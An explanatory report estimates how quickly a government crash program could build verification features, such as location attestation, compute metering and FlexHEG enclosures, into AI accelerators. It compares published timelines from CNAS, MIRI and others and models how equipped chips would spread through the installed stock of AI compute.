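# How fast a crash program could build verification features into AI chips

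## What verification features are and how a chip gets made

A verification feature is a function in or beside an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that lets an outside party check a claim about where the chip is or what its owner does with it. The chips discussed here are accelerators, which are data-center chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Researchers have proposed these features mainly for enforcing export controls and for checking possible agreements between states to limit AI development. Ansari (2026) sorted 20 such proposals by readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. How soon states could rely on them depends partly on what a crash program could do. In a crash program, a government supplies urgency, money and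 legal priority to get a device sooner than ordinary commerce would.

### What a chip could prove

A state that limits its own AI development loses ground if a rival secretly continues, and the rival has the same worry. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how this suspicion alone can push everyone into a race that each would rather avoid. Existing rules offer little reassurance. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Accelerators are a natural place to build in such a check because they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes a great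 many of them.

Location is the simplest thing to prove. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip holds, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometers away, since light covers about 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Using several servers narrows the region where the chip could be. An owner can slow the replies, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst about a chip whose delay they cannot explain. The more serious attack is to read out the key and load it into another device in a permitted country, which then answers in the chip's place.

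To prove how much computation a chip has done, a meter on the chip counts clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the chip signs the total. This is an attestation, a signed statement about a chip's identity, software or state. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has suitable counters, but they exist for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates using them as the cheapest way to meter computation and the weakest against an adversary. The totals add up to the true size of a training run only if every chip reports, which no meter can ensure by itself. A developer could understate the run by leaving some chips out, without forging any signatures.

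The hardest thing to verify is that the declared workload was the one that ran. In the schemes Ansari reviews, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at intervals and records which data the model was trained on between them. The chip can send cryptographic fingerprints of the snapshots to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors later repeat selected stretches of the training run. If the declared data do not lead from one snapshot to the next, the declaration was false. Nobody has yet produced a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

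Some proposals would restrict a chip's use as well as report on it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives offline licensing as one example. The chip needs a license, which it uses up as it computes, and it slows down or stops when the license runs out. Such a feature shares many parts with a reporting feature, such as the key and the meter, but a false alarm in a licensing feature can shut down a law-abiding customer's data center.

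### Where a feature can go

The easiest place to add verification features is software, meaning the drivers and cluster-management programs that data centers already run. These programs can list the accelerators in a cluster and show how they connect. But the owner controls the machine and can alter what the programs report. O'Gara and colleagues also find it unclear whether such programs could enforce limits that aren't easy to get around.

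Firmware is the low-level program stored on the device, and it runs before and beneath the owner's software. On current accelerators, a root of trust (a small protected processor and its keys) starts first and accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the owner cannot just swap in another version. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch, but says a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it.

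A designer can also add a second processor to the circuit board, next to the accelerator. In a design called FlexHEG (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), which Ansari reviews, this processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and monitors the instructions and data that pass. Both are inside a sealed enclosure, and the device erases its secrets if someone breaks in. In principle, the accelerator's own circuits don't have to change. The enclosure still has to let out a great deal of heat, and the published designs do not establish how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic went through a monitor.

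The fourth place is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across it, each of which checks for a current authorization. Ansari says each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects the true overhead is higher, because the blocks would also need defenses against attackers who measure the chip's power draw or disturb its voltage.

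Features later in this list tend to be more secure because each layer relies on the layers below it for information about the machine. Someone who controls the firmware can feed false readings to software that hasn't been tampered with, while altering the die requires laboratory equipment and has to be repeated on every chip. Later features also take longer to add because a factory has to make the lower layers.

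There are exceptions. A feature on the die that takes its settings from firmware is only as safe as the firmware. *BARE-AI* (2026), which describes an on-die monitor against attacks that flip bits in a model's weights, says that if an attacker compromises the trusted firmware, protection drops to whatever the underlying platform provides. And Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to harden physically than thousands of blocks exposed across a chip's surface, although an attacker would then need to break only that enclosure.

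### From architecture to volume production

A feature on the die has to go through every stage of a chip's development, starting with architecture. At this stage, engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory, which links to other chips and, in this case, what it must be able to prove. In logic design, they describe the circuits' behavior in a specialized language, down to what each storage element holds at each clock tick. They often reuse existing designs, and for a root of trust they can start from an open-source one such as OpenTitan or Caliptra.

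In design verification, engineers check before manufacture that the design does what it should. This is unrelated to verifying compliance with a treaty. Design verification overlaps with logic design and continues after it. Engineers simulate the circuits, run them on emulators and prove some properties mathematically. A security feature adds to this work because they must also show what the circuit will *not* do when given hostile inputs.

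In physical design, engineers use software tools to turn the logic into a layout. They place the transistors and route the wires between them, then check that signals arrive in time, that power and heat stay within limits and that the layout obeys the factory's rules. A block that arrives late in this stage can force its neighbors to move. Engineers then release the finished design to the factory for mask making, a step called tape-out. Masks carry the patterns that the factory prints onto silicon, and a leading-edge chip needs many tens of mask layers, or patterning steps, in sequence. A change before tape-out takes engineering work, but a change to the circuits afterward also requires a respin, in which the factory manufactures the chip again with some or all of the masks remade.

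In wafer fabrication, the factory builds many copies of the chip at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It lays down material, prints a pattern with light, etches away the unwanted parts, and repeats, building the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. Each layer sits on the one before, so the factory cannot make them in parallel. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and mounts them beside stacks of high-speed memory. Without this memory, an accelerator would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

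The first packaged samples go back to the engineers, who power them up, load firmware and look for faults that simulation missed. A serious enough fault means a respin. Chips that pass go through qualification before volume production begins. The manufacturer stresses samples with heat, humidity and voltage to learn whether they will last, and large customers try them in their own servers.

Each chip must also receive its secret key at some point during manufacture, which creates a problem that ordinary circuits don't have. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research group, counts up to ten parties that may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and similar steps. A state that doubts the chip has reason to distrust every one of those parties too.

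The last stage, replacing older chips, begins when new ones are delivered. Owners keep the older chips as long as they are worth running, so the installed stock, meaning all the AI compute in use, changes over gradually.

A feature's location determines how many of these steps it requires. Firmware for existing chips requires no manufacturing, though engineers still have to write and test it. A board or enclosure needs its own design, testing and production, but it can fit around an accelerator already in production.

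### Who the attacker is

Chip security usually protects a machine's owner from outsiders. Verification features have to guard against the owner, who has physical possession of the chip and may be able to tamper with it in private. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt its definitions. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A cloud company that is regulated and has a reputation to protect might fit this description. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

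CNAS also proposes a staged rollout that begins with firmware updates, then makes chips tamper-evident, and works toward tamper-proof ones. The stages match the settings fairly well. Signed firmware can be enough against an attacker who will not pay for a laboratory, but not against a covert attacker with a large budget. Defending against the second attacker requires tamper-evident chips, which are built so that physical interference leaves marks an inspector can find.

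Tamper-evidence can work even if inspectors don't check every chip. If a state has altered 1 percent of its accelerators and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. This assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips to draw from and can recognize signs of tampering, neither of which is easy. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a condition for deterrence from cryptography: the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. A state with a lot to lose from exposure may therefore comply even when the hardware is imperfect.

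Marks of tampering are useless against an attacker who does not try to hide it. The chip then has to be tamper-proof, which in this literature means that it resists a physical attack or disables itself in response. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats tamper-proofing as tamper-evidence with built-in enforcement; for example, a chip might destroy itself when someone opens its enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

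It is debatable which setting a treaty belongs in. Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. This seems right while a state wants to stay in the agreement. But a state that decides to leave goes from covert to open in a day, with the chips already in its buildings, and tamper-evidence then gives the other parties only a warning. Whether a warning is enough depends on what the departing state could do with those chips before anyone responded.

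### Three finish lines

There are at least three answers to how long any one feature would take, and it is not always clear which one a published estimate gives.

The earliest stage is a working prototype. A team can build one on programmable chips or a handful of modified boards, and it shows that the idea works under the tests the team thought of. Ansari notes that on-chip metering lacks even a prototype. The next stage is the first shipped unit, which has been through qualification and comes off a production line with its key installed. CNAS's much-quoted range of 18 months to four years covers technical effort at leading firms and does not include the time the resulting chips would take to spread.

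The third finish line is coverage of most installed compute. An agreement to limit AI development needs either this coverage or another way to monitor chips that lack the feature, because a state that wants to cheat will use those. If the world had 100 units of computing power without the feature and manufacturers added 25 with it, coverage would be 20 percent. Computing power is a better measure than the number of chips because a new accelerator does far more work than an old one. Every chip sold without the feature before the first equipped chips ship makes majority coverage take longer to reach. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer features that owners can add to existing accelerators over ones that need a redesign.

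The distance between the second line and the third therefore depends heavily on where the feature sits. Working firmware could in principle be installed on every compatible chip whose owner cooperates or can be compelled by an inspector. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors international limits on AI, outlines a system that fits around existing hardware and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. It requires no newly designed chips, but it does require guards, access controls and inspectors at each monitored site. A feature built into the die covers the installed stock only as fast as new chips replace or outnumber the old ones.

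## What researchers have estimated since 2024

Most published estimates of how long verification features would take to develop fall between one and five years. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the estimates cover different devices and are based on different definitions of completion, and several come from the same few researchers.

### Features built into new chips

The best-known estimate is CNAS's January 2024 range of 18 months to four years, which is for a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module checks that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating license. If either is missing, the module stops the chip from working, so it restricts use as well as reporting on it. CNAS thought chip firms could fill the gaps in their products with moderate effort by extending existing functions.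 It expected physical security to be the main difficulty, and thought leading firms would need at least 18 months to get it right.

CNAS also writes that developing and deploying such mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case. This is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 18 months, unless the optimistic case refers to the firmware version that CNAS proposes as a first stage.

The range is measured from the day leading firms put engineers on the problem, so it does not shrink as time passes. Ansari repeated it unchanged in April 2026, 27 months after CNAS published it. Ansari also adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment, a figure credited to the same CNAS authors, which brings the total to five and a half to eight years. Ansari worries that other countries may be able to make advanced chips themselves by then. Today a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United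 States make nearly all such chips, so a few governments can require a feature in all of those companies' chips.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a similar range for FlexHEG, the design with a second processor and a sealed enclosure. Their rough estimate is that if manufacturers build it into the accelerator's die or circuit board, changing all the leading designs might take one to four years from the start of active work. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, and Petrie and Aarne could say only that, according to some sources, a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout, which is toward the top of their range. The one-year end presumably requires a small change or a chip whose design is still open when work begins. Their total is 3.7 to 7.9 years once they include the time for new chips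 to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI (November 2024), estimates a lead time of two to five years for new chips, including the time for them to become a large share of all AI compute. This is much shorter than Ansari's estimate of five and a half to eight years, which covers roughly the same process.

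The low end of two years conflicts with other passages in the same report. Scher and Thiergart write that if location checks turn out to need chips with better security, that would probably add at least two years of development. They also expect any new accelerator to take more than a year to saturate the stock. Together these steps would take more than three years, so two years would be possible only if much of the security work were already complete.

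### The same function with and without new silicon

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long dozens of mechanisms would take to develop, and some of them do the same job at different levels of the machine. One example is a cap on the data that can pass between groups of chips. Thousands of chips training a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while a group of 128 chips that only runs a finished model sends out little more than text. A cap therefore obstructs training but hardly affects ordinary use, at least until developers find ways to train with less communication.

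Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for a cap that works through networking equipment, with inspectors and cameras to confirm that nobody has changed it. They estimate three to five years for a cap that manufacturers build into the chips. They also cite CNAS, which reported, based on an interview with an industry expert, that the compatibility between chips needed for a built-in cap was at least two years away. If the estimates are right, moving this function onto the chip adds two to three years but makes a treaty less dependent on access to the data center.

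Estimates also depend on the assumed attacker. A study by Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, concluded that software for checking a chip's location by timing its replies was feasible in the near future, and that the several dozen servers it needed would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the same method would take two to four years, although they think it may not require new hardware. They assume the attacker is a leading state that has the chip and wants its secret key, and they are not confident that existing chips could keep that key secret.

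Scher and Thiergart estimate that a firmware license on current chips would take one to three years, which is surprisingly long for a familiar idea. Ansari describes a RAND working paper from January 2024 that proposed cutting an accelerator to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires, and compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to a processor's features. Scher and Thiergart's estimate covers both design and implementation, so it presumably includes installing the license across many data centers as well as writing the code. Even then, they think the license is very unlikely to hold against a state unless another measure, such as cameras, reveals tampering.

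A chip feature may also be ready before the rest of the verification system. Inspectors need somewhere to repeat parts of a declared training run, and a developer will not send its model to a data center that might leak it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to six years to create a data center that both sides trust with this work. They think developers could start keeping the necessary records in less than a year.

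### Devices added to existing chips

Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years for a secure processor and enclosure that technicians add to existing chips or servers. They estimate that a version that only proves location would take one to two years to develop, then about a year to mass-produce and fit. The added processor can be much slower than an accelerator, which makes it simpler to design and easier to produce in quantity, but someone has to find the existing chips and get physical access to each one. In the same report, they estimate two to five years for the full FlexHEG design, which could also monitor and control what a chip does.

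Petrie and Aarne break the work down in more detail in a report commissioned by the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It includes a roadmap for a group outside the chip companies with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. The device would be a modified network interface controller, which carries data between an accelerator and the rest of the cluster. A processor there can check and encrypt the data going in and out, even if the accelerator itself isn't trusted.

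One of the roadmap's four projects adapts existing seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure that data centers could start using within one to three years. Inspectors have long used similar seals under nuclear treaties, although some have reportedly proved vulnerable. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for checking past use, and suggest a separate project for enclosures that could stop a state from tampering openly.

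Another project concerns the processor that would repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations to check whether they match what the developer declared. The team would study whether existing network controllers, such as Nvidia's ConnectX and Amazon's Nitro, could do this, and would design an open-source processor for future controllers. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to match the speed of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the total, and they think less might be workable.

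The remaining two projects are mostly software and mathematics. A team would create a language for recording what a group of accelerators computed and how data moved between them, along with methods for checking each step. Programs would then use these records to check whether the workload followed the rules, for example by counting the operations that contributed to a result or detecting whether the chips were training a model.

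Petrie and Aarne estimate the labor for each task but do not add it up. The low total below includes only the basic rule checks.

| Task | Low estimate (person-years) | High estimate (person-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 | 10 |
| Study of existing network controllers | 2 | 4 |
| Design of the new processor | 10 | 40 |
| Language for recording computation, with checks | 20 | 20 |
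| Tools that translate existing programs into it | 4 | 4 |
| Basic rule checks | 4 | 4 |
| More sophisticated rule checks | – | 10 or more |
| Total | 42 | At least 92 |

Petrie and Aarne think FlexHEG could be deployed within two to four years if integrating the parts is straightforward. They wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Even if work had begun when they published in April 2025, only the fast end of their estimate would have met that date. By the same estimate, a program that began in October 2026 would finish between October 2028 and October 2030.

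### Why so little labor takes years

Twenty-one people could do 42 person-years of work in two years, and 23 people could do 92 in four, so the roadmap's schedule is about what one would expect from a team of two dozen. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, the labor would cost between $17 million and $37 million. A government that considered this an emergency could easily pay for ten such teams. If the work were perfectly divisible, those 230 people could finish even 92 person-years of it in less than five months.

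Some of the work has to be done in sequence. A factory has to make the new processor before anyone can test it. Red teams, who test a device by attacking it, need an enclosure to attack, and if they get in, the designers have to change it and let them try again. The roadmap already runs tasks in parallel where it can. The team recording computation could build its prototype on programmable network cards while others design the secure processor, and the team writing rule checks could practice on ordinary software descriptions of AI models. A crash program would therefore have fewer easy ways to save time than it would in a project that does everything in order.

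The total also leaves out integration, which is a larger problem. Petrie and Aarne give no labor estimate for combining the four projects into a system that runs in a modern data center without slowing it much, though they consider this the main uncertainty. If integration proves difficult, accelerator designers would have to include FlexHEG in their own products, which would mean waiting for a new chip.

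The difficulty of integration depends partly on information that manufacturers and data center operators have but an outside group may lack. The checks rely on knowing exactly when an accelerator changes the contents of its memory. The enclosure depends on how often servers need repairs, because every legitimate repair is a chance to disguise tampering. The manufacturer also has to sign the firmware, which is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne say help from accelerator designers could speed up the work dramatically.

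This suggests that access is scarcer than engineers or money. A research group with $100 million cannot make Nvidia share its designs or sign new firmware, but a government may be able to. If so, a crash program would save more time by getting manufacturers to cooperate on the first day than by having ten times the budget.

The labor estimates may also be too low. The figure for designing the processor spans a factor of four, and the total excludes security testing of the combined system and volume production. Scher and Thiergart's report provides a loose check. It rates the main FlexHEG design as needing some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year, which is consistent with 92 person-years but also with twice as many. The report adds that implementing many of its mechanisms would take thousands of people.

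A proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives another reason to doubt the short end of the two-to-four-year estimate. It describes a three-year public program, costing about $30 million, to build much the same device, with a processor, an enclosure and control over the chip's data path. The program would end with a mature prototype, at level 5 or 6 on the nine-level scale that engineers use for technology readiness. Industry would then have to develop the design to full maturity, taking account of energy costs, performance and maintenance. The proposal's author also co-wrote the FlexHEG reports, so the same circle of researchers has proposed two to four years for deployment and three years for a prototype, with similar budgets. Both could be right, since Petrie and Aarne's figure depends on easy integration, but a planner would be unwise to count on the faster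 one.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates, the milestone each one covers, and the effort it assumes. It includes person-years and budgets only where the sources give them.

| Source and date | What someone would build | Time | Finish line | Effort assumed | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, January 2024 | Hardened security module on new chips | 18 months to 4 years | Adequate security developed | Leading firms work on it seriously | Authors' estimate |
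| Ansari, April 2026 | On-chip metering and similar features | 5.5 to 8 years (sum) | Wide deployment | Same as CNAS | Literature review; figures from the CNAS authors |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | Large share of all AI compute | Worldwide emergency | Quick judgment, low confidence |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Ready to use; extent of coverage not stated | Worldwide emergency | Quick judgment, low confidence |
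| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Added device that proves location only | 2 to 3 years (sum) | Fitted to existing chips | Worldwide emergency | Separate guesses for development and production |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG built into new accelerators | 1 to 4 years | Changes made to all leading designs | Manufacturers actively work on it | Rough estimate, with unnamed sources on design times |
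| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG through firmware or added parts | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Deployment; extent of coverage not stated | Third party with $10–100 million; 42 to at least 92 person-years | Roadmap with labor estimates by task |
| IFP, undated | FlexHEG-type processor and enclosure | 3 years | Mature prototype | Public program with about $30 million | Program proposal |

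### How much urgency the figures already include

Of these researchers, only Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume an emergency. They imagine worldwide political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. With political delays set aside, most of the time they estimate is for research and development. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of the results.

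CNAS assumes only that leading firms want to do the work. It suggests winning them over with promises about export markets, such as a government promise not to extend export controls to new countries if a firm builds in the required features. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years also starts only when a manufacturer is actively working on the change. Their roadmap and IFP's proposal assume a well-funded team and varying amounts of help from industry, but no emergency powers.

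Scher and Thiergart already assumed an emergency when they estimated two to five years for new chips, so their estimate should not be shortened because a government has declared one. The CNAS range leaves more room for a reduction, but nothing in it indicates how much.

Comparing the two estimates gives only limited evidence of how much an emergency would speed up the work. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for tamper-proof chips in an emergency, and the CNAS range for willing firms in more ordinary conditions falls entirely within that. Urgency may add little once manufacturers are on board, because the remaining engineering and testing can't go much faster. Or Scher and Thiergart may never have worked out how much time an emergency would save. This is plausible because their ranges are coarse. They give the same range for tamper-evident chips, even though tamper-proofing is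 harder and they rate it as less feasible. The ranges are wide partly because each category mixes methods that work on existing chips with methods that need new ones.

### How independent the estimates are

Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report, the FlexHEG report that contains the roadmap, and the study on chip location. CNAS produced its report with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. James Petrie, the roadmap's other author, also wrote *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which Ansari quotes on how long hardware takes to design and manufacture. The IFP essay came from the FlexHEG group, and Ansari uses CNAS's range.

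Scher and Thiergart are the most independent of the set. They made their own estimates, and their figures for new chips differ noticeably from the others. Still, they list the CNAS report as previous work for most of their on-chip mechanisms. They also thank Petrie, Caleb Withers, who co-wrote the CNAS report, and Gabriel Kulp, the lead author of the RAND paper, for discussion or feedback. (They add that the people they thank do not necessarily agree with them.)

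The eight rows of the table therefore contain roughly two separate judgments, and the people who made the later one had read the earlier one. If the 2024 CNAS paper was wrong about how hard it is to secure a chip against its owner, the mistake could have spread to most of the literature without anyone checking it, so the number of papers giving a range of a few years is poor evidence that the range is right.

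Most of these researchers also want governments or companies to start work soon, which could bias their estimates in either direction. A short estimate makes a feature look practical, while a long one makes an early start look necessary. CNAS uses long lead times to argue for beginning now, as do Petrie and Aarne.

Two estimates seem to come from closer to the chip industry. An expert told CNAS that the compatibility needed for on-chip bandwidth limits was at least two years away, and Petrie and Aarne's unnamed sources gave three years for a major architectural change. Both figures exceed the low end of the range in the report where they appear, which is 18 months for CNAS and one year for Petrie and Aarne. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason to treat the low ends as best cases for a feature on the die, even with a willing manufacturer.

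## From the first equipped chips to most AI compute

When the first accelerator with a built-in verification feature ships, nearly all of the world's AI compute will still lack that feature. A crash program that ended with that shipment would therefore do little to help anyone verify compliance with a treaty.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for a FlexHEG built into the accelerator includes this second phase. They allow one to four years for development, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new hardware generation until the previous one is no longer useful in frontier AI development. The second range comes from data collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At the short end, the second phase makes up almost three-quarters of the total, so a crash program that cut development from one year to six months would still need 3.2 years.

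### How new chips dilute the old ones

Old chips make up a shrinking share of AI compute even if nobody removes them, because the world keeps adding new ones. Suppose every accelerator sold after a certain date has the feature, no old chip is retired, and total installed compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the total is g<sup>t</sup> times as large and the amount without the feature is unchanged, so the share without it is g<sup>−t</sup>. If compute grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, that share is 43 percent after one year and 19 percent after two.

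The result depends on how fast compute grows. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. That figure measures new sales, but the installed stock will eventually grow at the same rate if sales growth holds steady. For now the stock is growing slightly faster. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and would grow about 2.7 times in 2026 if sales rose 2.5 times. Epoch's data on Nvidia chips since 2019 give a slower rate of 2.3 times a year. The table also includes a hypothetical slump in which compute grows only 50% a year.

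| Annual growth in installed compute | Time to 50% coverage | Time to 90% coverage | Time to 99% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times (newest rate for sales) | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 2.3 times (Nvidia chips since 2019) | 10 months | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 times (hypothetical slump) | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

If AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.3 times a year, half of it would have the feature about ten months after the first equipped chips launch. Adding those ten months to Petrie and Aarne's one to four years of development gives a total of roughly 1.8 to 4.8 years. Their own endpoint is much stricter. It falls 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch, when coverage would be 89 to 96 percent at the same growth rate.

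### How well the model fits past chips

Nvidia's earlier generations provide a test of the model, since a feature in every new chip would spread the way a new architecture does. In the first quarter of 2023, Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, made up 3 percent of Nvidia's installed computing power in Epoch AI's data. The total roughly quadrupled over the next seven quarters. The model predicts that the share from chips older than Hopper would fall from 97 percent to about 24 percent over that period, and the actual share fell to 23 percent.

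The model is less accurate for Ampere, the generation before Hopper. Nvidia's total installed computing power grew about tenfold between the second quarter of 2020 and the end of 2022, which should have reduced older chips' share to 9 percent. Their actual share was 13 percent because customers kept buying them. The installed computing power of Volta, Ampere's predecessor, grew by about 40 percent after Ampere appeared.

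Nvidia also kept selling Hopper chips after launching their successor, Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and the similar H200 still brought in 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in the first half of 2025. A government could shorten this overlap by banning sales of unequipped accelerators after a certain date, but buyers who knew the date in advance would have a reason to stock up.

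The error is larger if some manufacturers do not take part. Nvidia accounts for just over 60 percent of total AI compute, and Google and Amazon make up much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. If only Nvidia added the feature, coverage would level off near 60 percent. China is a harder case because it makes some of its own accelerators. About 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone there, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Petrie and Aarne's calculation assumes that all the leading designs change, and a treaty would need that to include the Chinese ones.

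Two smaller factors left out here have opposite effects. Chips take time to install after delivery, so the share of working chips with the feature lags behind the share of sold chips with it by perhaps one or two quarters. Retirement shortens the wait slightly, since the oldest chips are the ones without the feature. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals because the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With growth of 2.5 times a year, chips older than two years make up only 16 percent of the stock.

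### Why MIRI's estimate is shorter

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years for new chips includes the time for those chips to spread, which they expected to take more than a year. Subtracting one year leaves one to four years for development, the same as Petrie and Aarne's range. The two totals differ by 1.7 years at the short end and 2.9 at the long end, and all of that difference can come from the two pairs' estimates of how long it takes to displace old chips.

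In the model, one year of growth at 2.5 times brings coverage to 60 percent, well short of the 90 percent or so implied by Petrie and Aarne's wait. Ansari's four years for wide deployment would bring it to about 97 percent. The differences between these estimates have more to do with how much unequipped compute a treaty can tolerate than with chip engineering.

The exact match in development times is probably partly luck, since Scher and Thiergart assumed a worldwide emergency and Petrie and Aarne did not.

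### What a percentage leaves out

The amount of unequipped compute does not fall as coverage rises. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak rate of 8-bit operations. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year and the first equipped chips shipped at the end of 2028, there would be about 310 million H100-equivalents without the feature by then. All of them could still be running two and a half years later, when coverage reached 90 percent. For comparison, Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

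Fast growth in AI compute therefore helps after the first equipped chips ship, but before then it adds to the number of chips without the feature. If a crash program brought the first shipment forward by one year, to the end of 2027, about 125 million H100-equivalents would lack the feature instead of 310 million. This may be the best argument for spending heavily on development. Every later milestone would come only a year sooner, but the amount of compute that inspectors have to deal with by other means would be permanently 60 percent smaller.

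If an agreement halted chip production a year after the first equipped chips shipped, 40 percent of compute would lack the feature, and that share would fall only as owners retired old machines. A treaty that only slowed production would also delay the spread of the feature, but by less. Growth could also slow for ordinary commercial reasons. Epoch expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 and sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue afterward.

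The displacement estimate also depends on the largest training runs continuing to grow, which is partly why old chips become useless for frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But a treaty that caps training would stop or slow this growth among the states that obey it. A cluster large enough to train a leading model when the cap took effect would still be large enough years later, and better algorithms could let it do more. For such a treaty, the 2.7 to 3.9 years is an estimate of how soon old chips become a small fraction of the total, not how soon they become harmless.

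### Replacing old chips faster

Governments could direct the new chips to replacing old ones instead of adding to them. If AI compute grows 2.5 times a year, factories would produce as much computing power in the first nine months as the entire unequipped stock. If every new accelerator replaced an old one of equal capacity, coverage could approach 100 percent in those nine months, compared with 50 percent under ordinary growth. Total AI compute would not grow during that time, and someone would have to make sure that the old chips left service.

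Epoch AI's price data allow a rough estimate of what replacing existing chips would cost. Epoch lists an H100 at about $25,000 and reports that Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025. One H100-equivalent of new chips therefore costs about $11,000, and replacing everything sold by the end of 2025 would cost a little over $200 billion. Replacing the 310 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2028 would cost about $3.4 trillion at the same prices, or $1.5 trillion if performance per dollar improved by 30 percent a year, the historical trend according to Epoch. These figures exclude servers, networking and labor.

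Starting with the largest users would be cheaper. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the 16 million then in operation. If they had the same share when equipped chips began to ship, replacing all their compute would take about the first three months of production. Their share will probably be larger by then, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

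However, owners can sell or rent out their old machines. xAI's first large data center, Colossus 1, started up in 2024, and in 2026 the company agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Replacing chips at the leading sites first would make today's leading developers easier to check, but without further controls, the old machines could give a secret project cheap compute.

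When equipped chips are scarce, a few could still be useful in a narrower role. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using them only to evaluate finished models, with results that other countries could trust. This needs far fewer chips than monitoring a whole training run. The evaluations would show what a declared model can do but could not reveal an undeclared one.

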